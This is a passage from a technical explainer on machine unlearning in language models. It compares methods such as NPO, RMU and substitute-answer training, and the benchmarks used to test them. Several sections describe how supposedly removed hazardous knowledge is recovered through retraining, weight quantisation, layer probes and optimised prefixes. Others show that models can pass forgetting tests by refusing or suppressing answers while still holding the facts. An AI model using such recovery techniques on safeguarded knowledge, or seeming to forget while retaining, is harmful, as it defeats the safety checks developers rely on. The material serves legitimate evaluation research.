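$$w=\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta},\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

At the start $r$ and $w$ are both 1, so NPO and gradient ascent begin identically. Suppose $\beta=1$ and training has made "bankrupt" a hundred times less likely. Then $w$ is 0.02, so the push is a fiftieth as strong as under gradient ascent. The constant $\beta$ sets how soon the push weakens. With $\beta=0.1$, a common choice, $w$ is still 0.77 at that point and reaches 0.02 only when the text is $10^{20}$ times less likely than before. A long passage can become that much less likely because its probability is a product over many tokens. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $w$ approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient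 ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance the weights move from their starting values grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. When they combined NPO with ordinary training on other data in tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, the model gave fluent answers in its usual style but with the wrong facts. If the method had the same effect in Tessling's case, a user might read a fluent but false sentence about her moving abroad.

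NPO's updates shrink as the model moves away from its original state, but the goal is to match the retrained reference model, which does not appear in the loss. The updates may therefore shrink too early or too late. NPO is more stable than gradient ascent, but *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that it had a weaker effect on the targeted data.

### Protecting everything else

Developers usually add a second loss, computed on a retain set of examples that the model should still handle well:

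$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The retain loss may be the ordinary training loss, which combined with ascent gives a method called gradient difference. It may instead penalise any change in the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss.

Stronger protection of what a model should keep can also improve its forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2, general ability improved and the model came closer to the retrained reference on the forget set. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO changes the facts that fill them. Raising the weight further, to 5, weakened the forgetting.

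A retain set also doesn't protect all other knowledge equally. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make a model forget some invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse. Its answers about real authors worsened less, and its general knowledge hardly changed. In Tessling's case, facts about other small businesses that failed in 2009 would probably be most at risk, and a retain set of random web pages might contain none of them.

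When a developer receives many requests to remove data, each round of training starts from a model that earlier rounds have altered. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods and found that they performed poorly with successive requests and with large amounts of data to forget.

### Training on substitute answers

In an early attempt to make a language model forget a whole body of text, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books. To avoid the problem with "Ron" and "Hermione", they estimated what a model that had never read the books would predict at each point in the text, and trained Llama-2-7B-chat to predict that instead.

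They estimated these predictions in two ways. First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books. A token whose logit rises in this reinforced copy probably has something to do with the books, so they subtracted the rise, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$:

$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\max(0,\;v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}).$$

They set $\alpha$ to 5. If further training on the Tessling notice raised the logit for "bankrupt" from 6 to 7 and left "abroad" at 4, the generic logit for "bankrupt" would be $6-5\times1=1$, and "abroad" would become the target. The method works poorly when the original model is already nearly certain of the next word, since that word's logit has little room to rise.

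The second way used a dictionary. GPT-4 generated a list of about 1,500 expressions typical of the books, with ordinary replacements such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Jon" for Harry. The researchers substituted these into the text, ran it through the original model and recorded its predictions. Then they combined the two estimates and trained the model to make the resulting predictions when given the unaltered text. This weakened the link between the name Harry Potter and magic without removing the name.

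The training took about one GPU hour, compared with 184,000 to build the model. After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to zero, and scores on general benchmarks had dropped only slightly. The model completed the sentence about Harry's two best friends with "a talking cat and a dragon". But it still named Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools, and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that it readily gave facts about the books in Russian.

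Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to estimating the retrained reference's output, but it also teaches the model to make up facts. When asked who Harry Potter is, the trained model described him as a British actor, writer and director. A made-up career does no harm to a fictional character, but it could be worse for Tessling than the truth. The method may also work less well on a bankruptcy notice, which consists almost entirely of standard wording. Eldan and Russinovich warn that it may depend on the unusual names and phrases that fill the Harry Potter books and that non-fiction often lacks.

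### Representation misdirection

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, trained on the hidden states instead of the output. Their aim was to make models worse at helping someone build biological or digital weapons. An early version of the method, called CUT, took the difference between the hidden states for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a subject, and pushed hazardous text in the novice direction. The version now in general use, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes it towards a random vector:

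$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f\in F}\big\|h_\ell(x_f)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r\in R}\big\|h_\ell(x_r)-h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x_r)\big\|^2.$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer $\ell$, $u$ is a random direction fixed in advance, $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $R$ is the retain set. The first term moves hidden states on the forget set to the target. The second keeps hidden states on the retain set where they were in the original model.

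If the first term reached zero, every token of the forget set would have the same hidden state at layer $\ell$, and later layers could not distinguish one sentence from another. In practice the match is only approximate. Users who ask about the targeted subject tend to get guesses or gibberish.

RMU therefore acts on the model's internal activations, unlike the losses based on probabilities, which act on its output. But Li and colleagues changed the weights only at layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. Earlier layers still compute exactly what they did before, so a probe that could find a fact there in the original model would still find it.

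In 2024, CUT lowered the accuracy of a model called Zephyr-7B on Li and colleagues' biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its average score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores fell sharply in introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forgotten material. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) says these methods disturb hidden states without regard to which features they carry, although wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap in those states.

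RMU also needs careful tuning. Hidden states grow longer in deeper layers, and Ren and colleagues cite a finding that RMU fails to converge when it pushes them towards a short target. An adaptive version fixes this by scaling the target to the length of each original hidden state.

The direction of the target vector also matters. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one that represents truthfulness. The models still lost the hazardous knowledge, and they also did better on a test of truthful answers, so the procedure can add a new behaviour while it suppresses an old one. A retrained model would not have hidden states pushed towards a chosen vector. If its training data had left out Tessling's bankruptcy, it would process her name like any other unfamiliar name, and its reply would probably be coherent.

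### What the benchmarks measure

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models. To build it, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. They compare the result with a reference model trained only on the remaining authors. Training the reference model takes little compute, because both models start from the same general-purpose model and the invented facts appear nowhere else.

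The main measure, the truth ratio, compares the probabilities of false and true answers to a question:

$$R=\frac{\text{average probability of five false answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded true answer}}.$$

Both are adjusted for answer length. A statistical test then checks whether the ratios from the unlearned model and the reference model could come from the same distribution. A p-value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting, though it only means that the test found no clear difference. The two-author version has just 40 questions, so passing it is weaker evidence of forgetting than passing the 20-author version, which has 400. No method that Maini and colleagues tried passed even the two-author version without ruining the model. A few months later, in tests by Zhang and colleagues, NPO passed it easily and was the only approach to pass the 20-author version.

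MUSE uses real text, namely the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. It checks whether a model continues passages word for word, answers questions about them, and reveals that it was trained on them. The other criteria are general ability, large forget sets and successive requests. The test for traces of training relies on the fact that models usually find text they have trained on less surprising than new text. It computes

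$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{retrained}}},$$

where $A$ is an AUROC for telling the forget set from similar text that the model never saw. If the retrained model scores 0.5 and the unlearned one 0.9, the result is 0.8, while a perfect match would give zero. A positive result means that the training went too far. The model now finds the forgotten text stranger than text it has never seen, which reveals that someone tried to remove it. In 2024 most of the eight methods reduced copying and correct answers, but only one avoided severe leakage of this kind.

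*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can be made to forget 200 famous people about whom they already hold a great deal of information. The benchmark supplies only each person's name, so the developer has to produce the forget set (the text used to train the forgetting), for instance by having the model write about the person. The more than 13,000 test questions include role play, reversed questions and other attempts to get around a block. In the paper's experiments, these attempts and fill-in-the-blank sentences drew out more of the targeted information than plain questions did.

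WMDP consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, covering knowledge close to what an attacker would need. Unlearning counts as successful if the model then scores near 25%.

| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Evidence of forgetting | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | True answers no longer favoured more than in the reference | Yes |
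| MUSE | Novels or news articles | Little copying, few right answers, no trace of training | In the score for traces of training |
| RWKU | Facts about famous people | Few right answers, even under attack | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous technical knowledge | Accuracy close to guessing | No |

### Silence that scores as forgetting

RWKU and parts of MUSE use ROUGE, which measures overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, and treat a lower score on the forget set as better. This can mislead. In Maini and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on questions about the invented authors before it was trained on them, because a plausible guess shares many words with the true answer, and 0.98 afterwards. A model that replies "I can't discuss that" would score close to zero, so it would appear to have forgotten more than a model that was never trained on the authors.

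ROUGE is more useful when the unlearned model's score is compared with the retrained model's. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) made this comparison on TOFU and found that models trained with several unlearning methods scored far below the retrained model, which it took as a sign that their answers were mostly nonsense.

Benchmarks try to prevent cheating by also testing what a model should retain, so a model that refuses everything fails. But a model that refuses only questions about the material to be forgotten can pass these tests and still get a near-perfect forgetting score. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) gives an extreme example. Asked about a time-travel device from the Harry Potter books, a model said that it had never heard of one and added a wink, a reply the paper lists under correct unlearning.

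Writing a refusal does less to lower a model's score on WMDP, at least as Li and colleagues score it, because they take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest logit, even if the model would have written something else. But a model trained to always pick A would score about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, the same as a model that knows nothing.

Suppressing a model's answers is less likely to distort the truth ratio. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 and the false ones 0.05 on average, a ratio of 0.1. If refusal training makes all of these answers a thousand times less likely, the ratio is still 0.1, which shows that the model still favours the true answer. The test works only if researchers train the reference model, a step missing from some of the studies that Yoon and colleagues criticise. Even then, the truth ratio measures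 only output probabilities, not hidden states.

Each fact in TOFU also has a single source, whereas real requests may involve information that appears elsewhere in the training data. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that included near-copies of the examples to be forgotten. Most methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, failed to remove the influence that the target shared with its near-copies. In their image tests, retraining without the target also failed to remove it. They count this as a failure of retraining, but under the retraining standard the result is correct. The same would be true if a trade gazette outside the forget set also reported Tessling's bankruptcy.

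### Which methods lead in 2026

No method is best on every measure. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys research up to August 2026 and draws on OpenUnlearning, a project that compared methods on TOFU under matched conditions. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, ranked above RMU on a combined score for memorisation, privacy and general ability. RMU suppressed memorised answers more strongly but lost more general ability.

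The ranking of methods depends on how their scores are combined. OpenUnlearning used the harmonic mean, which a single low score can pull down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. Gradient difference suppressed the target strongly but scored badly on privacy because it diverged from the reference model. It ranked higher when the privacy score was left out. A developer who only wants to stop the model from talking about Tessling could therefore prefer a different method from a developer who wants to hide that the model ever trained on the notice.

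Much recent work tries to make updates smaller and more precise. ReGLU, a method in the survey, trains a small add-on, a LoRA adapter, and keeps its changes away from directions that matter for the retain set. Combined with gradient difference, it lowered Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on WMDP's biology and computer security questions to 35.1%, compared with 38.1% for a rival adapter method, while keeping at least 95% of the MMLU score. This is progress among adapter methods, but CUT had already suppressed more in 2024, when its two scores averaged about 27%. Ren and colleagues point out that LoRA freezes the original weights, so it can't erase what they hold. If the developer stores the adapter separately, anyone with access to both files can run the model without it.

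## What remains inside a model after its outputs are suppressed

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) act only on a model's output probabilities, so a low score on the forget set is not enough to tell whether the model has stopped computing a fact or only stopped stating it.

### An output layer that ignores the fact

A toy model shows how an output layer can hide a fact that the hidden state still encodes. Its last hidden state is $(0,s)$, where $s$ is 1 for people who went bankrupt and −1 for people who didn't. Its vocabulary has two tokens, "bankrupt" and "solvent", and the output matrix has the row $(1,2)$ for the first and $(0,-2)$ for the second. The logits are therefore $2s$ and $-2s$. For Tessling $s=1$, and softmax gives "bankrupt" a probability of

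$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{-2}}\approx 0.98.$$

Suppose unlearning changes the rows to $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$. Both logits are now 0 and the probability is 0.5, whatever $s$ is. But the hidden state is unchanged, so anyone who looks at its second number can still read $s$. The output layer still responds to the first number, so the model can still use whatever that number encodes.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turned this idea into a theorem. For a direction $v$ in the hidden state and an output matrix $W$, they define

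$$\Delta(v)=\min_{\lambda}\max_i\big|(Wv)_i-\lambda\big|.$$

A small $\Delta(v)$ means that moving the hidden state along $v$ barely affects the output probabilities. In the toy model, $v=(0,1)$ and $\Delta(v)$ falls from 2 to 0.

Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, $C$ the text the model has read so far, $R$ the last hidden state and $Z$ the next token. Mutual information, $I(A;B)$, measures how much learning $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. The theorem splits the position of $R$ along $v$ into an average for each value of $S$, written $\mu_S$, and leftover noise with variance $\tau^2$. If $\Delta(v)\le\varepsilon$, then

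$$I(S;R)\ge\tfrac12\log\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\operatorname{Var}(\mu_S).$$

Here $N$ is the entropy power, a measure of how widely $\mu_S$ is spread. The first bound depends on the layers that compute the hidden state, and the second depends on the output layer. Training can therefore push the second bound to zero without changing the first.

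The theorem needs stronger assumptions than the toy model does. The noise along $v$ must follow a normal distribution, and the remaining variation must be independent of both the fact and the prompt. In an ordinary language model, the prompt determines the hidden state, so there is no such noise. The first bound also guarantees nothing for a yes-or-no fact, because $N(\mu_S)$ is zero when $S$ has only a few possible values.

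The two bounds also concern different quantities. Only the second is conditional on the prompt, so it limits what the output adds for someone who already has the prompt. Suppose every prompt names one person. A hidden state that encodes only the name "Nora Tessling" then carries full information about her bankruptcy in the first bound's statistical sense, because the name and the bankruptcy always occur together. This holds even if the model was never trained on the notice. The theorem is best read as a formal version of the toy model, which is enough to prove that a model can retain information without outputting it. Only experiments can show whether real unlearned models work this way.

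### Generating answers from earlier layers

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for leftover information in an unlearned model by training a probe, in this case a new output layer, for each of the model's layers. These probes generate free text, while earlier ones mostly selected from a few given answers. Each probe started as a copy of the model's own output layer. The researchers trained it on 80% of the forget set (320 questions for TOFU) and tested it on the other 20% (80 questions).

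Before unlearning, the model scored 56.3 for continuing MUSE's news articles word for word. It scored 0.3 after NPO and 0 after SURE and SAM, two variants designed to be more robust. Probes on several layers still recovered a significant part of the text. One question was in which year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish (the correct answer is 2005).

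| Method | Model's own answer | Answer from the probe at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2004 | 2005 |
| SAM | 2001, adding that the article gives 2002 | 2005, then repeated fragments |
| SimNPO | 2000 | 2005 |

All three models got the year wrong, and the probe got it right each time. But newspapers around the world reported that John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that was never trained on this article might also favour 2005.

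On the biology questions in WMDP, the ranking of methods depended on the test. RMU looked most thorough in the multiple-choice version, where it left an accuracy of 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But in the free-text version, the probes recovered much more from the RMU model than from the other two. A model can fail a multiple-choice question just by ranking a few tokens incorrectly at one position, while still retaining much of the underlying information.

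On TOFU, the probes also found more information in the hidden states than in the answers for almost every unlearning method, but the difference was one of degree, because the models' answers still revealed some of that information. The share of answers that implied the correct one fell from 26.7% to between 15.6% and 22.4%. A measure of leakage over 64 sampled answers was 84.3 before unlearning and between 75.9 and 96.7 afterwards.

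None of these experiments probed a model that had never trained on the facts. The "original" comparison is the model before unlearning, which shows how much information there was to remove but not how much a probe can guess. This gap is serious because the probe for Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights and was trained on answers of the same kind as those in the test. TOFU was split by question, so a probe could be trained on some questions about an author and tested on others about the same author.

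*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that such guessing can raise accuracy. The team took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, and trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about the fictional writers in TOFU. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about these people. Some of what the probes recovered may also come from guessing, but guessing can't explain everything. The researchers who ran the probes also applied the layer-28 probe to a model trained with their own method, PARS, to resist such probes, and there it failed on the stag-party question. Running the same probes on a retrained reference, which both TOFU and MUSE make possible, would show how much guessing leaves unexplained.

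### Copying features back into the model

Another kind of test puts part of the original model's activity into the unlearned one and checks whether the lost answer returns. Jang, Lee and colleagues (*Suppression or Deletion*, 2026) did this with image classifiers. They took a network pretrained on a large image collection, trained it further to sort pictures into ten classes, and used 12 methods to make it forget one class (birds in one dataset and gas pumps in another).

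With sparse autoencoders they picked out 20 features that the original network used for birds. Removing these features lowered its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 points and hardly affected the other classes. The researchers then ran each bird picture through both networks and changed the value of each bird feature $j$ in the unlearned one to

$$\hat h_j=h_j^{\text{unl}}+10\,\big(h_j^{\text{orig}}-h_j^{\text{unl}}\big).$$

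A factor of 1 would copy the original value. The factor of 10 overshoots it, so a feature at 0.1 in the unlearned network and 0.5 in the original ends up at 4.1. The table gives percentage accuracy on the forgotten class for five of the methods. Each restored figure is for whichever of three layers gave the best result.

| Method | Birds, unlearned | Birds, restored | Gas pumps, unlearned | Gas pumps, restored |
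|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the pretrained network without the class | 0 | 99.6 | 0 | 99.0 |
| Training on random labels | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.8 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100 | 0 | 95.9 |
| SSD (dampens selected weights) | 1.3 | 48.3 | 0 | 38.6 |
| EU-K (resets layers) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the 12 methods exceeded 80% on both datasets, and Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class.

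The first row makes that conclusion hard to accept as it stands. The retrained network had never seen the bird pictures it was supposed to forget, yet the test restored it almost completely. Jang and colleagues attribute this to general features the network learned in pretraining. Those features are a problem if the aim is to remove the whole concept of a bird. Under the retraining standard, though, this network is an example of perfect unlearning, so a high restoration score doesn't show that unlearning failed.

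A simpler problem is that the bird features come from the original network. Their effect shows that the unlearned network's later layers still respond to such features when someone supplies them, but not that its earlier layers still compute them. Similarly, if a researcher copied the original model's hidden state for Tessling into an unlearned model, the copied state would supply the information about the bankruptcy. The zero for EU-K is also ambiguous, because the reset layers may no longer respond to the copied features as they did before, even if the layers before them still produce those features.

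### One number that hides a feature

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used a network small enough for them to trace every contribution. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers, then outputs estimates of all 16. Two of the features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions in the hidden state, so a linear edit that removes B also removes A.

The researchers trained the network to stop reporting B but kept the encoder fixed, so B stayed in the hidden state by design. The output for B is a score plus a constant called the bias, with negative results set to zero. If the score is 0.3 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent, a bias of −0.5 makes the output zero in both cases. With a bias of −0.2, the output is 0.1 when B is present and 0 when it is absent, so the difference reappears. When the researchers restored only the bias to its earlier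 value, the average AUROC for detecting B rose from 0.505 to 0.815 across 100 networks. Recovery was partial, as the restored output caught 35.5% of the inputs that contained B when false alarms were held to about 1%.

They also tried replacing the negative scores with their absolute values. This raised the output for B, but mainly when B was absent, and the AUROC was 0.159. Even an empty input produced a strong report of B. The same mistake is possible with language models. An edit that makes a model write "bankrupt" after every baker's name would also produce the right answer about Tessling. It counts as recovery only if the model gives that answer for her and not for bakers who stayed in business.

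The outcome changed when the encoder could train too. The size of B's contribution to the hidden state fell from 0.2 to about 0.002, and restoring the bias had no effect. A linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.511, close to chance, which looks like removal. A more flexible probe built from decision trees still reached 0.722, though adding a little noise to the hidden state reduced that to chance. So a feature that has almost vanished by one test may still be detectable by another. Training on the 15 other outputs alone shrank B just as much, apparently because B interfered with features that shared its space. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way.

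### Recovering facts that nobody taught again

In many recovery tests, researchers train the unlearned language model a little further and check whether the lost facts return. How much this proves depends on what the extra training data contains. If the data includes a newspaper notice about a bankruptcy that the model was meant to forget, the model may just learn about the bankruptcy from scratch, as a model that had never seen the notice would.

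Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. They made a model unlearn a collection of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and asked it about the remaining fifth. The facts were independent, such as the years of unconnected historical events, so learning some did not help the model guess the others. Correct answers about the remaining fifth must therefore come from information still in the weights.

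Their definition of removal has the same logic. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal requires

$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0.$$

Under the definition, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 rather than 1948, and the training data had reflected that, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. The definition only suits answers that are practically impossible to guess, so for Tessling a tester should ask for the year of the bankruptcy.

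The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for the test. Deeb and Roger reported

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods the researchers tried: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. In these tests, the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. With RMU, accuracy on the held-out years still came back when the researchers unlearned so aggressively that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

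The rate slightly overstates recovery because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. Suppose the original model gets 70% and the unlearned one 62%, which gives a rate of 89%. Guessing among four options yields 25%, so the model has recovered 37 of the 45 points above chance, or 82%. A model that had lost everything would still have a rate of 36%. But chance can't account for recovery on this scale. With 157 questions, a guessing model would get about 39 right, and more than 52 right only about 1% of the time.

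Two controls support the test. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and ran the retraining on a model that had never learned any of them. Its accuracy on the held-out people reached at most 31.2%, so the model learned very little from the retraining itself. The second control used a model with deliberately hidden facts, much like Kaleem's blocked models. The researchers trained birth years into the first half of the layers and then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other people's birth years brought it back to 83%, which shows that the test can detect facts known to be in the model.

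A rough calculation shows why passing a test on a set of facts is better evidence that a model kept them if it was trained on other facts than if it was retrained on the same ones. Suppose a model is equally likely to have kept or lost the facts. We retrain it on them, and it then passes the test. If a model that kept them passes 95% of the time and one that lost them passes 80% of the time, the probability that it kept them rises only from 50% to 54%. If we instead train it on other facts, and the corresponding figures are 70% and 1%, a pass raises the probability to about 99%.

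Later work has found the same pattern in other models. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) unlearned facts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, retrained it on 10 or 30% of them, and recovered many of the rest. Training on 1,000 general instructions also restored facts in most of the models tested. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used ordinary web text. Zephyr-7B had answered 64.6% of biology questions correctly before unlearning and 7.4% after it, far below chance because the model often gave no answer. After the extra training it answered 64.7% correctly. General web text contains some biology, but 100 training steps were enough in most of their runs, which is very little training for teaching a subject. Feng and colleagues cite a case in which RMU had lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9%, and training on only five examples from outside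 the forget set raised it to 62.4%.

### Rounding the weights

The clearest evidence involves no training at all. Developers often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights so that it needs less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this can undo unlearning. With $N$ bits per weight, the rounded value is

$$Q(w)=d\cdot\operatorname{round}\!\Big(\frac{w}{d}\Big),\qquad d=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

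If the largest weight in a group is 200, the step $d$ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 9, both values round to 0 at 4 bits and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 3.1 and 9.4, so most of the change survives. Developers keep unlearning's changes small to protect the model's other abilities, so coarse rounding tends to give the unlearned model and the original nearly the same weights.

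The table gives MUSE scores for continuing passages from the Harry Potter books word for word. GA stands for gradient ascent. Each unlearning method includes a retain loss.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| GA, limiting changes in predictions on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
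| GA, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO, limiting changes in predictions on the retain set | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Averaged over methods with a retain loss, the models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Rounding the weights to 4 bits uses no text, so the models can't have learned anything from it, and it did not raise the score of the model retrained without the forget set. Three of the four unlearned models in the table must therefore have kept long passages of the novels. The contrast was smaller on questions about the plots. At 4 bits, the unlearned models scored 32 to 35, the retrained model 24 and the original 37, so a large part of those scores reflects what a model can answer without having read the forget set.

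Newer methods hold up better after 4-bit rounding. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) scored 5.8 for copying the MUSE news articles and 0.9 for copying the novels, both below the scores Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured for retrained models. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reduced the return of forgotten content, by perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights. The early failures under rounding therefore depended on the methods used, and developers can train against them.

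### When the test does the teaching

Some reported recoveries are at least partly new learning. Reisizadeh and colleagues also retrained their MUSE models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. The SimNPO model's score for copying news articles rose from 13.9 to 78.9. It had scored only 56.3 before any unlearning, so the retraining must have added something to whatever the model had retained.

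In one of the main experiments in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) retrained models on the whole forget set after unlearning. One unlearning method had lowered accuracy on that set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and retraining raised it to about 77%. They take such easy reversals as a sign that the information was only suppressed. Quick relearning is some evidence of that, but they would also need to know how quickly a model that had never seen the data learns it.

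In image classification, *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tried to restore a forgotten class in networks retrained without it and in networks unlearned with SCRUB. On one dataset, an existing relearning method raised the retrained networks' accuracy on the class from 0% to between 20 and 89%. For the SCRUB networks, accuracy after relearning ranged from 1 to 65%. A tester who looked only at recovery would wrongly conclude that the retrained networks had kept more information about the class.

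Prompts can carry answers too. Feng and colleagues examined an automated search for a 100-token prefix that makes an unlearned model answer WMDP's biology questions. Specifying the right option for 55% of about 1,300 questions takes roughly

$$1300\times\log_2 4\times0.55\approx1430\ \text{bits},$$

and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. In principle, then, the prefix could contain the answers. To test this, they optimised a prefix on a copy of a small Llama model that they had overtrained on the test questions, and then gave it to the ordinary version. Accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8%, so the prefix had passed on information that the ordinary model did not express without it.

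They also warn that scores depend on the answer format. The prefix search reached 53.9% when they scored the letter the model ranked highest, but 26.3% when they scored the text it wrote. Retraining showed a similar difference, especially for models unlearned with NPO. A model that picks the right letter but can't write the answer may have recovered less than the letter-based score implies.

Running the same recovery test on the retrained reference would address most of these problems. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless extra training should ideally not bring the target back in a model that was retrained without it. The paper also found that recovery depends heavily on whether the extra training text shares the syntax of the forgotten text, so the reference has to receive exactly the same extra training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points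 out that a model whose accuracy rises from 30 to 50% gains less than one that rises from 10 to 45%, but ends up giving more correct answers. Accuracy on held-out facts after the extra training is therefore a better measure of what came back than the size of the rise.

### When nothing comes back

Some models recover little or nothing of what they unlearned when they are retrained. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) unlearned five topics in a model and then retrained it on two of them. The model answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three topics after 200 steps of retraining, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Xu, Yue and colleagues found one case in which a model lost the targeted material, kept its other abilities and did not recover, though they call the loss only "seemingly irreversible".

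Even then, another attempt might succeed. Deeb and Roger's test relies on retraining to weaken a general tendency to withhold the facts. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining the model to state some of them might not recover the rest. Deeb and Roger also tested a method designed to resist further training, and recovered the information after trying a wide enough range of settings. SURE, a method designed to survive rounding, reduced copying of news articles to zero in Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiments. After 75 steps of retraining, its copying score was 39.5, not much lower than the 41.5 for ordinary NPO. Part of that may be new learning, but SURE's resistance to rounding evidently did not make it resistant to retraining.

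A recovery test can also fail because the model is badly damaged. Xu, Yue and colleagues report that changed prompts, worked examples and rounding all failed to recover information from models whose general performance had collapsed, but retraining restored some of these models. Without retraining, it would have looked as if unlearning had worked on those models.

How a model learned a fact may also affect how thoroughly the fact can be removed. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birth years by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, recovery rates stayed below 35% for two of the three methods. If the original model answered these questions almost perfectly, a model that had never learned the birth years would score about the same. TOFU's facts are also taught by fine-tuning, so unlearning methods may look more thorough on TOFU than they would on a newspaper notice from the pretraining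 data. But Deeb and Roger tried only one dataset of this kind.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested whether passing an unlearning test shows that a model has lost the information. They trained nine small models from five families on invented facts and built a matching reference model for each that was not trained on those facts. They then produced 820 unlearned versions and tested them with new wordings. In versions that looked adequate on the wordings used in training, the facts were still about 17 times as probable as in a model that had never learned them. A stricter test with new wordings rejected 498 versions and passed 322. Only 28% of those that passed were close enough to the reference level to count as equivalent.

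The researchers also built models to pass the tests without forgetting anything, by subtracting 10 from the logits of the answers the models were supposed to forget and changing nothing else. The facts were still encoded exactly as before in all 45 cases, but in 12 of them the model passed every output-based test.

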